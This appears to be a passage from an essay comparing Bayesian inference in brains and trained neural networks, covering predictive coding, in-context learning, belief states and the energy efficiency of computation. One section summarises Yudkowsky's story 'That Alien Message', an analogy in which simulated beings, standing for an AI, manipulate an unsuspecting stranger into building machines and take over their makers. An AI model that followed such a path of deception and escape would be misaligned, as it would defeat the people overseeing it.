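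*Corticofugal regulation of predictive coding* uses a control that can separate the effect of surprise from that of repetition. In its oddball sequences, one tone makes up 90% of the sounds and another makes up 10%. In its "cascade" sequences, ten tones play in a regular order, so each is as rare as the oddball, but none repeats back to back and none is surprising. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes for a tone when it is the oddball, 8 when it is in the cascade and 4 when it is the common tone. Of the six extra spikes for the oddball, four would reflect the lack of repetition and two would reflect surprise. Using such controls, neuroscientists have found error-like responses in single neurons of anaesthetised rats and awake mice. These responses appear below the cortex and grow stronger towards the auditory cortex.

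Another solution is to make repetition unexpected. Suppose an animal repeatedly sees three identical pictures followed by a different one. The last picture is a "local" oddball because it differs from those just before it, but the animal has come to expect it. If four identical pictures then appear, the last one is a "global" oddball because it breaks the overall pattern. Neurons tired by the repetition should respond to it weakly, so a strong response would be hard to explain without prediction.

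Predictive coding did poorly on this test in *Adaptation, not prediction, drives neuronal spiking responses in mammalian sensory cortex* (Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), for which collaborating laboratories recorded spikes across the visual areas of mice and monkeys. Responses to local oddballs were strong, began early in layers 2 and 3 and travelled up to higher areas, as the theory predicts, but fatigue can also explain these responses. The researchers concluded from the global oddballs that prediction does not drive spiking in the sensory cortex. Some of them think genuine prediction errors emerge in the prefrontal cortex, which would make prediction more a matter of thought than of sensation. The work was still an unreviewed preprint when they retitled it *Stimulus history, not expectation, drives sensory prediction errors in mammalian cortex*.

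The negative result conflicts with scans and scalp recordings, which have shown that sensory areas respond to broken patterns. Those methods pool the activity of huge numbers of cells, so they are poor evidence about whether particular neurons signal prediction errors. But a missing response in the visual cortex counts against predictive coding only if the animal had learned the pattern. The recordings from rats and mice also suggest that hearing may work differently from vision.

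Omitting a stimulus is a further test, since neurons cannot respond to silence merely because they are not fatigued. *Evidence for a hierarchy of predictions and prediction errors in human cortex* (Wacongne et al., 2011) reports brain responses measured from outside the head while people listened to groups of tones. Leaving out the final tone produced a larger response when people expected it to differ from the others than when they expected it to be the same. Fatigue does not easily explain this difference, which supports the idea that the human brain predicts sounds, but the result cannot show whether separate cells carry the prediction errors.

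### Decodable and used information

An experimenter can often read uncertainty from neurons even if the brain does not, which is a difficulty for all these recordings. Haefner and colleagues point out that the retina already contains probabilistic information, because anyone who knows how its cells respond can apply Bayes' rule to their activity. They therefore say that neurons represent a probability distribution only if later stages of processing treat the neurons' activity as a distribution and follow the rules of probability.

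In *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) argue that even this definition is too weak, because researchers can always find assumptions under which a computation counts as probabilistic. They propose two stricter conditions. One is that the signal should track uncertainty whatever causes the uncertainty. A neuron that becomes less active in dim light may represent brightness rather than uncertainty. If it represents uncertainty, it should respond the same way when fog or a very brief glimpse makes the animal equally unsure.

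Monkeys did not meet this standard in *Selective encoding of priors for flexible categorization but not Bayesian inference*. Two macaques had to report whether a spot had moved while their eyes were jumping to a new position. They relied more on the prior when the eye movement added noise, as they should under Bayes' rule, but less when the experimenters added noise to the image. The study concludes that the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements, encodes priors for sorting stimuli into categories but not for Bayesian inference.

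Lippl and colleagues' other condition is that the representation should help the animal learn new tasks. In a common test, a monkey judges which way dots are moving and can choose a small, certain reward instead of risking a wrong answer. Monkeys take the certain reward more often when the dots are hard to judge, but they could have learned this as a habit for that one task. An animal with a usable probability should also learn new tasks that depend on the same uncertainty, such as combining the dots with another cue, faster than an animal that has only learned when to take the certain reward.

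Even a signal that meets both conditions might not cause the behaviour. Showing that it does requires an intervention, such as silencing a region to see whether choices change. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* does this in four macaques to separate signals that contribute to a decision from signals that merely accompany it. But silencing a visual area also removes the animal's information about the stimulus, so worse performance would not show that the animal had been using the area's information about uncertainty.

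A more informative experiment would change the encoded uncertainty without changing the best estimate. In the apple example, raising the variance of the visual signal from 0.25 to 4 while keeping its centre fixed should move the final judgement from 2.2 inches to 2.8. The subject should also accept a guaranteed reward more often. If the judgement only became more erratic, the intervention would have added noise without changing what the brain treats as uncertainty.

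A similar test could show whether the mice used the prior that Findling and colleagues found. If they did, removing a prior of 4 to 1 in favour of the right, which is worth 2 bits, should lower the probability of "right" from 80% to 50% on a trial with no visible pattern. If the pattern supplies 7 bits in favour of "right", the probability should fall only from 99.8% to 99.2%. An intervention that only made the mouse less inclined to turn the wheel one way would have much the same effect at every contrast.

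In *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, researchers did something close to this in an artificial network that had to track when the better of two options changed. They pushed its activity along the direction that encoded the probability of a change, which biased its choices. They also pushed it in a random direction as a control. Doing the same in an animal means stimulating many neurons selected for what they encode. *Single-Cell Perturbations Reveal Selective Modulation of Causal Connectivity During Decision-Making* describes a version of this in mice. The experimenters imaged several hundred neurons in a typical session and chose up to nine of the most selective for each of four kinds of information. On a later day, they perturbed those neurons, along with random ones for comparison.

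Choosing neurons by their activity is also risky, because an active neuron may contribute little to behaviour. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) showed that this mismatch can occur in artificial networks, where they could perturb every unit and measure the result.

Testing predictive coding requires manipulating the predictions. If higher areas send predictions that cancel expected input, switching off those connections should make neurons respond to expected stimuli as though they were surprising. *Corticofugal regulation of predictive coding* uses a laser to silence the cells that run from the auditory cortex to a hearing centre in the midbrain while the animals listen to the oddball and cascade sequences. This should remove any prediction that arrives through those cells but leave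 fatigue within the midbrain intact.

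## Do trained neural networks perform Bayesian inference?

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial neural network, alter any of them, and inspect the data it learned from. Nobody can do this with a brain. Networks therefore offer a cleaner test of whether a system can learn to follow Bayes' rule without being programmed to.

### Why prediction rewards Bayesian answers

Suppose a scribe writes many texts. For each one, the scribe picks one of two coins at random, tosses it many times and writes H for heads or T for tails. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. An engineer trains a network on these texts to predict the next letter, without building in any information about the coins or Bayes' rule.

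Suppose a text begins heads, heads, tails. Coin A had a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 chance of producing this opening, and coin B had a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 chance. The coins were equally likely beforehand, so the posterior odds for coin A are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. The best prediction of heads weights each coin's rate by that coin's probability:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Of all the texts in the library that begin this way, 68% continue with heads. The network's average loss on the fourth letter therefore depends on its answer as follows:

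| Probability the network gives to heads | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 bits |
| 67% (the share of heads so far) | 0.905 bits |
| 68% (the Bayesian answer) | 0.904 bits |
| 80% (certain that it is coin A) | 0.962 bits |

Training lowers the average loss, so it pushes the network towards predicting 68%. Predicting the share of heads so far works nearly as well here, but after a single head that rule gives 100%, and the loss is infinite if tails follows. The Bayesian prediction after one head is still 68%, because only the surplus of heads over tails matters. The network's prior comes from the library. If the scribe had used coin A for nine texts in ten, the best prediction after heads, heads, tails would be 78%.

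Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, proved the general version. A predictor's average loss equals a minimum that no predictor can beat, plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of its predictions from the Bayesian ones. The loss is therefore lowest when its predictions match the Bayesian ones. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, point out that this result holds for any architecture, so it can't show whether a particular network can reach the minimum.

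The proof also doesn't show how a network produces the ideal predictions. A memorised table of eight answers would cover every three-letter opening, although openings of 100 letters would need about 10³⁰ entries. The predictions are ideal only for the library's text. If the scribe miscopied one toss in ten, the best network would predict the letters the scribe wrote rather than the actual tosses.

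### Networks trained to imitate Bayes

Müller and colleagues based a training method on their proof. A program draws a task from a chosen prior, generates a small dataset from it, and hides one of the answers. It trains a transformer to predict the hidden answer, then repeats the process with new tasks. The trained transformer can then make a prediction from a new dataset in a single pass, with no further training.

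"Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference" tested a transformer on Gaussian processes, a family of priors over smooth curves for which the exact answer is known. The transformer's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the smoothness of the curve was also unknown, so that no exact formula existed, the transformer predicted better than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than either.

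That method gives only predictions. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained transformers to produce samples from the posterior itself for several common statistical models. They report that the samples were similar in quality to those from the best conventional methods. But *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that transformers had more trouble matching the Bayesian predictor as the number of dimensions and the number of mixture components in the prior increased.

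Agarwal and colleagues designed tasks that a network could not solve by memorising. In one, each sequence used a new random pairing of 20 symbols with 20 others, revealed one pair at a time. Each symbol has only one partner, so after 16 pairs the next symbol has four possible partners, and Bayes' rule gives each a probability of 25%. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, and the training set contained 100,000. On new pairings, a small transformer's predictions diverged from the exact Bayesian ones by only about 0.001 bits on average. A plain feedforward network of similar size did far worse.

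Architecture can also determine whether the same training objective produces nearly perfect inference or none. When the task was to look up one of 16 pairs shown earlier, the transformer was always right. An LSTM, an older design that compresses everything it reads into a fixed-size memory, was right 0.5% of the time, no better than chance.

These are strong results about what transformers can do, but the researchers trained each network on the same kind of problem they tested it on, with a prior they had chosen. Developers train language models on human writing, for which nobody can write down the prior.

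### In-context learning as inference

In-context learning is a trained language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 continued with "Polish" when given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". Nobody had trained it to learn from lists of examples, and such lists are rare in ordinary prose.

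Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model is inferring what kind of document it is reading. A biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that predicts biographies well must first recognise that it is in one, much as the coin network must work out which coin it is dealing with. Its prediction is an average over the possible kinds of document, which Xie and colleagues call concepts:

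P(next word | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(next word | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Xie and colleagues proved that the probability of the right concept approaches one as examples accumulate, if each example provides more evidence for that concept than the odd transitions between examples can take away. The transitions are odd because real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Suppose each example adds 3 bits in favour of "biography" and each jump removes 1 bit. Five examples then provide a net 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1 from an even start. If each jump removed 4 bits, more examples would make the inference worse.

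The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly. Xie and colleagues tested the idea on real networks by training transformers and LSTMs on artificial documents generated from hidden concepts. Both kinds of network learned in context, and the hidden concepts were crucial to this. But larger networks learned better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory doesn't explain.

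Later work showed that a network can follow Bayes' rule with more than one prior. According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), networks trained on a mixture of tasks learn either a "memorizing" predictor, whose prior contains only the tasks seen in training, or a "generalizing" one, whose prior covers the whole range those tasks came from. Suppose training used only coins that land heads 30% or 70% of the time. After five heads in a row, a memorizing network would put the probability of another head at 69%, while a generalizing network that considered every rate equally likely would put it at 86%. Both are Bayesian, so calling a network Bayesian means little until someone specifies the prior. A researcher who picks the prior after seeing the network's answers faces the same objection that Bowers and Davis raised about models of people.

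### Language models fail a strict test

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) devised tests that depend little on the prior. The tests apply to exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. A Bayesian predictor of such data can't learn anything from data it generates itself.

In the coin example, the prediction after heads, heads, tails is 0.68. If the network writes the next letter itself, it writes H 68% of the time, after which its prediction should rise to 0.765, and T 32% of the time, after which it should fall to 0.5. On average the prediction stays where it was:

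0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68

A model has what mathematicians call the martingale property if adding its own guesses to its input leaves its predictions unchanged on average. Falck and colleagues call a violation of this property an "introspective hallucination".

Falck and colleagues gave language models such as Llama 2, Mistral and several versions of GPT the results of 50 coin tosses and had them continue the sequence. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 further tosses, more of them left that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT models tested on invented patient records failed too. They concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

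The tests by Falck and colleagues rule out exact Bayesian prediction of exchangeable data, but a language model has no guarantee that a list of H's and T's came from a single coin. Real documents change subject, and a Bayesian whose prior allowed the coin to change partway through would also fail the tests. Falck and colleagues also suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse than the largest GPT-3 because OpenAI had trained them further to follow instructions.

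Model design explains part of the contrast with Müller and colleagues' results. Their transformer received no information about the order of its data, so order could not affect its answers. Language models need word order to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail the test and measure how much the failure worsens their predictions. After 256 coin tosses, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lost 0.020 bits per prediction relative to the Bayesian answer, and the 14-billion-weight version lost 0.011. The researchers mixed each model's prediction with 1% of a uniform guess to avoid infinite losses. With few examples, the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies.

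These losses are small compared with the roughly one bit of information in each toss, but the remaining errors aren't negligible. The smaller model's probability of heads was off by about 4 percentage points on average, while an ideal observer's uncertainty after 256 tosses of a fair coin is only about 3 points. On a harder task, continuing a series of paired numbers, the same model still lost 0.13 bits per prediction after 100 pairs.

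Researchers disagree about where such errors come from. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, blame poor priors more than faulty updating. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found faults in the updating too. They adapted Ward Edwards's experiment with bags of poker chips and tested seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion weights. For tosses of an unknown coin, their reference prediction is

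(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of tosses)

After 75 heads in 100 tosses, this gives 74.5%. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' were often too close to 0% or 100%. A poor starting belief is unlikely to explain the overshooting, because the evidence from 100 tosses should have outweighed it.

Samanta and colleagues also had the models read one viewer's film ratings, identify which of four types of viewer had given them, and predict the rating for another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type but not reliably better at predicting the rating. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Bayesian reference had more detailed information about each type, but it still suggests that a model can hold a fairly good belief and fail to use it in a prediction. In another task, models that talked with someone about a personal dispute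 were more inclined to side with that person than models that only read the same account, although the same evidence should lead to the same beliefs. All seven models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

### Belief states inside transformers

Good predictions can't show what happens inside a network, so other researchers have looked inside the network for the posterior itself. They usually work with hidden Markov models, processes that move at random between hidden states and emit symbols. A predictor that knows the process still has to infer the current state from the symbols, and its posterior over the hidden states is called its belief state.

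With two coins, the belief state is a single number, such as the 0.8 for coin A, and lies on a line between 0 and 1. With three hidden states, it is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule. For some processes, the set of all reachable points is a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

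In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on such a process and looked for the fractal in its residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. A linear regression from those 64 numbers to the true belief states reproduced the fractal closely. The pattern appeared gradually during training. The regression still reproduced it when they fitted it on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

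But the network might represent only its next prediction. In the coin example, the probability of heads is 0.2 + 0.6 × the belief in coin A, so each can be calculated from the other. To distinguish the two, Shai and colleagues used a process in which two random bits precede a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but a good predictor must remember the first to predict the third. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between the true belief states well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). So the network had kept information that was useless for its next prediction but would matter for a later one.

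These processes had at most five hidden states. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network calculates its beliefs by anything like Bayesian updating, or whether it uses the representation they found.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the work to six open language models trained on ordinary data. They fed each model 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them invented for the study. Each language model had to work out the process as it read and then track the hidden state. After about 15,000 letters, a linear regression could recover the belief state with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

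The researchers then altered the model's internal activity at the last ten letters to encode a different belief state, and the model's predictions moved to what that belief implied. Inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect. This experiment is close to the intervention on encoded uncertainty that would settle similar questions about neurons. The result makes it much less likely that an outside observer can decode the belief state but the model doesn't use it.

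Changing the belief usually changes the next-letter prediction too, so the intervention may have worked through the prediction alone. Balcells and colleagues could change the belief in later layers without changing the current prediction, but they could not show that this affected predictions further ahead. They had also chosen processes that the models predicted well, and even on these, Qwen3.5-9B's output was typically only as accurate as a predictor that looks at the last three to five letters. Better predictions could often be read from its inner layers than from its output, which fits the finding of Samanta and colleagues that models don't always use what they have inferred.

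Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tried to use text closer to prose than coin tosses or invented letter sequences. A program nudged a language model in one of eight directions while the model wrote ordinary-looking text, and the active direction drifted around a ring. A smaller network trained on this text identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for chance. Its internal states predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49, but a network trained on text in which the direction jumped at random reached 0.41. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the eight directions, and only the small remainder is evidence that the network had learned how the hidden variable moves.

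The method can also give misleading results. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a group of internal features can form a triangle-like shape just because each covers a different part of some shared variable, even if the group doesn't encode a mixture of possibilities. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that language models' beliefs often lie on curved surfaces, which linear methods describe poorly.

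This research is some of the best support for Yudkowsky's claim because it located part of the Bayes-structure that he says accurate predictors must contain. He also expects a few Bayesian parts among makeshift ones, and the results fit this, since the same models encode good beliefs in their middle layers but make crude errors in their answers.

### Predicting brain activity from language models

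If networks and brains both infer hidden causes, their internal states might be similar. To compare them, researchers give the same sentences to people in a brain scanner and to a language model. They fit a regression that predicts brain activity from the model's internal activity, then test it on sentences left out of the fit.

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models in this way. In some brain recordings, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that was not due to measurement noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain's language system is built for prediction.

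Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, dispute that reading. Within a single language model, the layers that best predict the next word are not the ones that best match brain data. They argue that language models fit brain data because the models capture many features of language, such as word meaning and grammar, that any system for understanding sentences would need. The fit therefore doesn't show that the brain and the model share a purpose.

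Some of the fit may not come from language. A brain scanner's signal changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences in a passage produce similar readings. If the fourth and sixth sentences are in the training set and the fifth is in the test set, averaging the readings for the fourth and sixth predicts the fifth fairly well, whatever the sentences mean. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* that when earlier researchers had split the data this way, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the recordings better than language models did. Once they corrected for this, sentence length and position accounted for the success of untrained models, and those two features together with simple word meanings accounted for most of the success of trained models on one widely used dataset.

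More direct evidence for prediction has a similar weakness. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded from electrodes in the brains of nine people with epilepsy as they listened to a podcast. They could partly identify each word from activity before the word began. But neighbouring words are related, so activity left over from "peanut" carries information about "butter" even in a brain that predicts nothing. Schönmann and colleagues (2025) found the same apparent signs of prediction when they replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech itself, which can't predict anything.

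Language models remain among the best tools for predicting the brain's responses to language. This shows that some of the same information is present in the models and the brain, but not that either represents a posterior, because none of these studies compared brain activity with a known belief state.

### Backpropagation and learning in the brain

Two systems could also be alike in how they learn. Engineers train nearly all large networks by backpropagation, and most neuroscientists doubt that the brain could carry it out in its standard form. A network with only two connections shows why.

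Suppose an input of 1 passes through a connection of strength 1 to a middle unit, then through a connection of strength 2 to the output. The middle unit's activity is 1 and the output is 2. If the correct output is 3, the error is 1. Strengthening the second connection by a small amount raises the output by that amount. Strengthening the first connection by the same amount raises the output by twice as much, because the second connection doubles the effect. Backpropagation therefore changes the first connection twice as much as the second, which it calculates by multiplying the error by the strength of the second connection. A real synapse has no known way to detect the strength of another synapse further along.

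Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, showed that a network can sometimes learn even when its feedback connections don't match the exact strengths of its forward connections. They sent errors back through fixed random connections, and the forward connections gradually adjusted until the random feedback became useful. This worked on fairly simple problems. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, found that this method and target propagation, the alternative that Cannell favours, did much worse than backpropagation on harder image-recognition tasks.

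Predictive coding offers another route. It holds the output at the correct value of 3 and lets the middle unit's activity, h, settle where the squared errors are smallest:

(h − 1)² + (3 − 2h)²

The minimum is at h = 1.4, which leaves an error of 0.4 at the middle unit and 0.2 at the output. Each connection then changes in proportion to the error at its far end times the activity at its near end, both of which are available locally. Before scaling by the learning rate, the first changes by 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the second by 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28. Backpropagation changes both connections in the same direction, but in a ratio of 2 to 1 instead of 1.4 to 1. If the correct answer influences the network only a hundredth as strongly, the predictive coding ratio becomes 1.96 to 1. Whittington and Bogacz (2017) proved in general that predictive coding can come close to backpropagation under conditions like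 these.

Predictive coding's differences from backpropagation could even be an advantage. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, describe a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon whenever it sees a river. One day an injured ear keeps it from hearing the water. Backpropagation would weaken the connections that both expectations share, so the bear would also expect less salmon. In predictive coding, neural activity settles before the connections change and compensates for this side effect, which protects the expectation of salmon. The researchers report that predictive coding interferes less with old knowledge and learns better from few examples.

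The mathematics shows only that a brain could learn in a way similar to a deep network without breaking the known rules of synapses. It doesn't show that the brain learns by predictive coding. The circuit needs error signals, and Westerberg and colleagues' recordings cast doubt on whether the visual cortex produces them. No one has shown that an alternative to backpropagation can train a language model as capable as today's best.

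### What each kind of similarity would license

If a network and a person both answer 68% after heads, heads, tails, it is reasonable to expect them to agree on similar sequences, but their matching answers support little beyond that. Different processes can produce the same outputs, in networks as well as in people. Language models' good predictions on short runs of coin tosses are therefore weak grounds for trusting their judgement in unfamiliar situations.

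Similar internal representations would justify stronger conclusions. If both systems hold a belief in coin A and use it, changing that belief should change their behaviour predictably, including on tasks that neither system has met. Interventions on language models have begun to show this for small artificial processes. But the resemblance could come from the coins, since any accurate predictor of those texts has to track the surplus of heads over tails. Finding that quantity in two systems is therefore no evidence that they acquired it in the same way or can learn other things equally well.

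A shared learning rule would bear most directly on forecasts about AI. Cannell's claim that engineers have already found much the same method as the brain depends on it, and so does his conclusion that no much better method remains to be found. The evidence for a shared rule is currently the weakest of all. Even a proven match would leave many questions unanswered, because a learning rule determines how a system changes with experience, and the experience supplies the prior. If one copy of a network were trained on a library that used coin A half the time, and another copy on a library that used it nine times in ten, the two would draw different conclusions from the same three letters.

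## How far above the human brain could a machine go?

A machine could surpass people by learning more from the same evidence or by doing more computation. Yudkowsky thinks there is vast room for both. Cannell also expects machines to surpass people, but he thinks the brain already makes good use of its energy, so machines will have to get ahead mainly by being bigger and training longer.

### A message from the stars

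Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140. One night some of the stars begin to change, one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes encode 4,194,304 bits over about seven weeks, then stop for ten years. Physicists and code-breakers spend those years studying the data and work out that the bits form a grid, which may show objects in five-dimensional space. A second grid supports this idea because it fits small movements of such objects. A third shows how they accelerate, and the fifth matches people's predictions almost exactly.

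Much later, people conclude that their universe is a simulation running on the senders' computer, and that the senders are not very bright. The people talk their way onto the senders' internet and get an unsuspecting stranger to mix the chemicals for a series of tiny machines. The takeover lasts three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people in the simulation. In Yudkowsky's analogy, the senders represent humanity and the people represent an AI.

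He concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a Bayesian superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might rank the theory below Newton's, but the theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". It might even think of the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

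The standard behind this claim is Solomonoff induction, which treats every hypothesis as a computer program that outputs a stream of observations. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so a law of nature that takes ten more bits to write down than another starts out about 1,000 times less probable. As observations arrive, the method discards every program that got one wrong, and the others keep their relative weights.

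Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to learning from data. One more bit can't be expected to remove over half of the remaining probability. Suppose programs with a share p of the total weight predict a 1, and the rest predict a 0. The expected share removed is

p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

The expected loss of weight is largest when p, the share of the weight that predicts a 1, is 1/2. Half the weight is then lost whichever bit turns up. If 90% of the weight predicts a 1, a 0 would remove that 90% but should turn up only 10% of the time, and a 1 would remove the other 10% and should turn up 90% of the time. Each case contributes 9%, so the expected loss is 18%. If every program predicts the same bit, the expected loss is zero.

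If each bit rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, 20 bits could pick out one hypothesis in a million. One frame from a 640 × 480 webcam contains about 7.4 million bits, so the limit is far above anything people achieve. But most of those bits are redundant, and many of the rest have no bearing on gravity.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because some programs never finish and no general method can identify them all. Even trying every program of up to 100 bits would take far too long, as with the 100 true-or-false hypotheses discussed earlier. Yudkowsky gives his characters ten years to think about each frame, so his story is as much about thinking time as about evidence. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to making full use of its data.

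### What three frames can show

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Titotal accepts that an observer could learn a lot from the first few frames of video. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its centre move further than those near its edge, while some disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other. From this, a clever observer could infer that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame could reveal acceleration. After that, additional frames quickly become less informative, and frame 21 adds little to the first 20.

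Attraction between masses is much harder to see. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times as much. On video, the apples fall side by side without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's law of gravity. To reconcile the law with the video, the observer would have to suppose that something outside the picture is about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in it. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is inside an accelerating spaceship, and either explanation would fit equally well. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kg, a purpose-built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

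The difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's is smaller still. Near the Earth's surface, relativity's corrections are roughly

GM / (Rc²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. This is a little under one part in a billion. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped at the first frame has fallen 2.2 centimetres by the third, so the correction is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, less than the width of an atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, it is over 60 million times too coarse. Filming more apples would not help much, because an observer who doesn't know the Earth's mass would mistake the correction for very slightly stronger or weaker gravity.

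Astronomers could test Einstein's theory because they had tracked Mercury for centuries. Its orbit turns about 40 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's law predicts. They also photographed a solar eclipse to check that the Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds.

Yudkowsky did not say that three frames would confirm relativity. titotal argues against a stronger claim than his, that the AI would consider these theories likely, and admits that other readings are possible. Whether the AI would consider relativity at all depends on how simple the theory is. One commenter on the post argued that it may be about as simple as Newton's law, because Einstein's equation is short. titotal replied that Newton's law needs fewer symbols and is far easier to program. The commenter answered that a law can be simple even if its consequences are hard to calculate.

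The way apples fall gives the commenter some support. Heavy and light apples fall at the same rate, which is a coincidence in Newton's theory but follows from Einstein's, where gravity is a curvature of space and time. The accelerating spaceship that titotal offers as a rival explanation is similar to the thought experiment that led Einstein to general relativity.

Even so, a hypothesis on the list may be of little use. Suppose relativity takes 40 more bits to write down than the rule that everything accelerates downwards at a constant rate. Its odds against that rule start at about one in a trillion and stay there as long as both fit the video equally well. An AI could consider such a hypothesis but could not sensibly plan around it. titotal also reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer-generated. The software that made them contained neither theory of gravity,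 so anyone who had deduced relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed.

Yudkowsky's claim is therefore defensible as a claim about which hypotheses an AI could think of, but it would mislead readers who took it to be about what an AI could know. A real AI would have more evidence, as titotal agrees, because it could read about Mercury in a textbook. But evidence would still limit it where nobody has made the relevant measurements. If existing data fit both "this new drug damages the liver" and "this new drug is safe" equally well, more thinking won't settle the question.

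Problems such as mathematical proofs are at the other extreme, because they need no new observations. Machines have the most room to surpass people where the evidence already exists and people lack the time or skill to work through it. They have the least room in tasks such as combining sight and touch, where people are already close to the ideal observer.

### Energy and the Landauer limit

Yudkowsky and Cannell disagree about how efficiently the brain uses energy to compute. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay written as imaginary dialogues, Yudkowsky estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. He attributes this to cells having to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before it can fire again. He had earlier told Horgan that each synaptic operation gives off around a million times the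 minimum heat, and asked why anyone would expect the brain's software to be closer to optimal than its hardware. Cannell replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that Yudkowsky is "completely out of his depth" on this subject.

A rough calculation shows how they can reach such different conclusions about the same organ. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Assume that its synapses handle 10¹⁵ signals a second. Each signal then costs

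20 / 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules ≈ 125,000 electronvolts

Whether this is wasteful depends on the standard of comparison:

| Operation | Proposed minimum energy | How many times more the brain spends per signal |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit (the Landauer limit) | 0.018 electronvolts | 7 million |
| Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally | 0.32 electronvolts | 390,000 |
| A comparable analogue multiplication, according to Cannell | 6,000 electronvolts | 21 |

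The number of signals is uncertain. With Cannell's own estimate of 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, every figure in the last column would be ten times larger.

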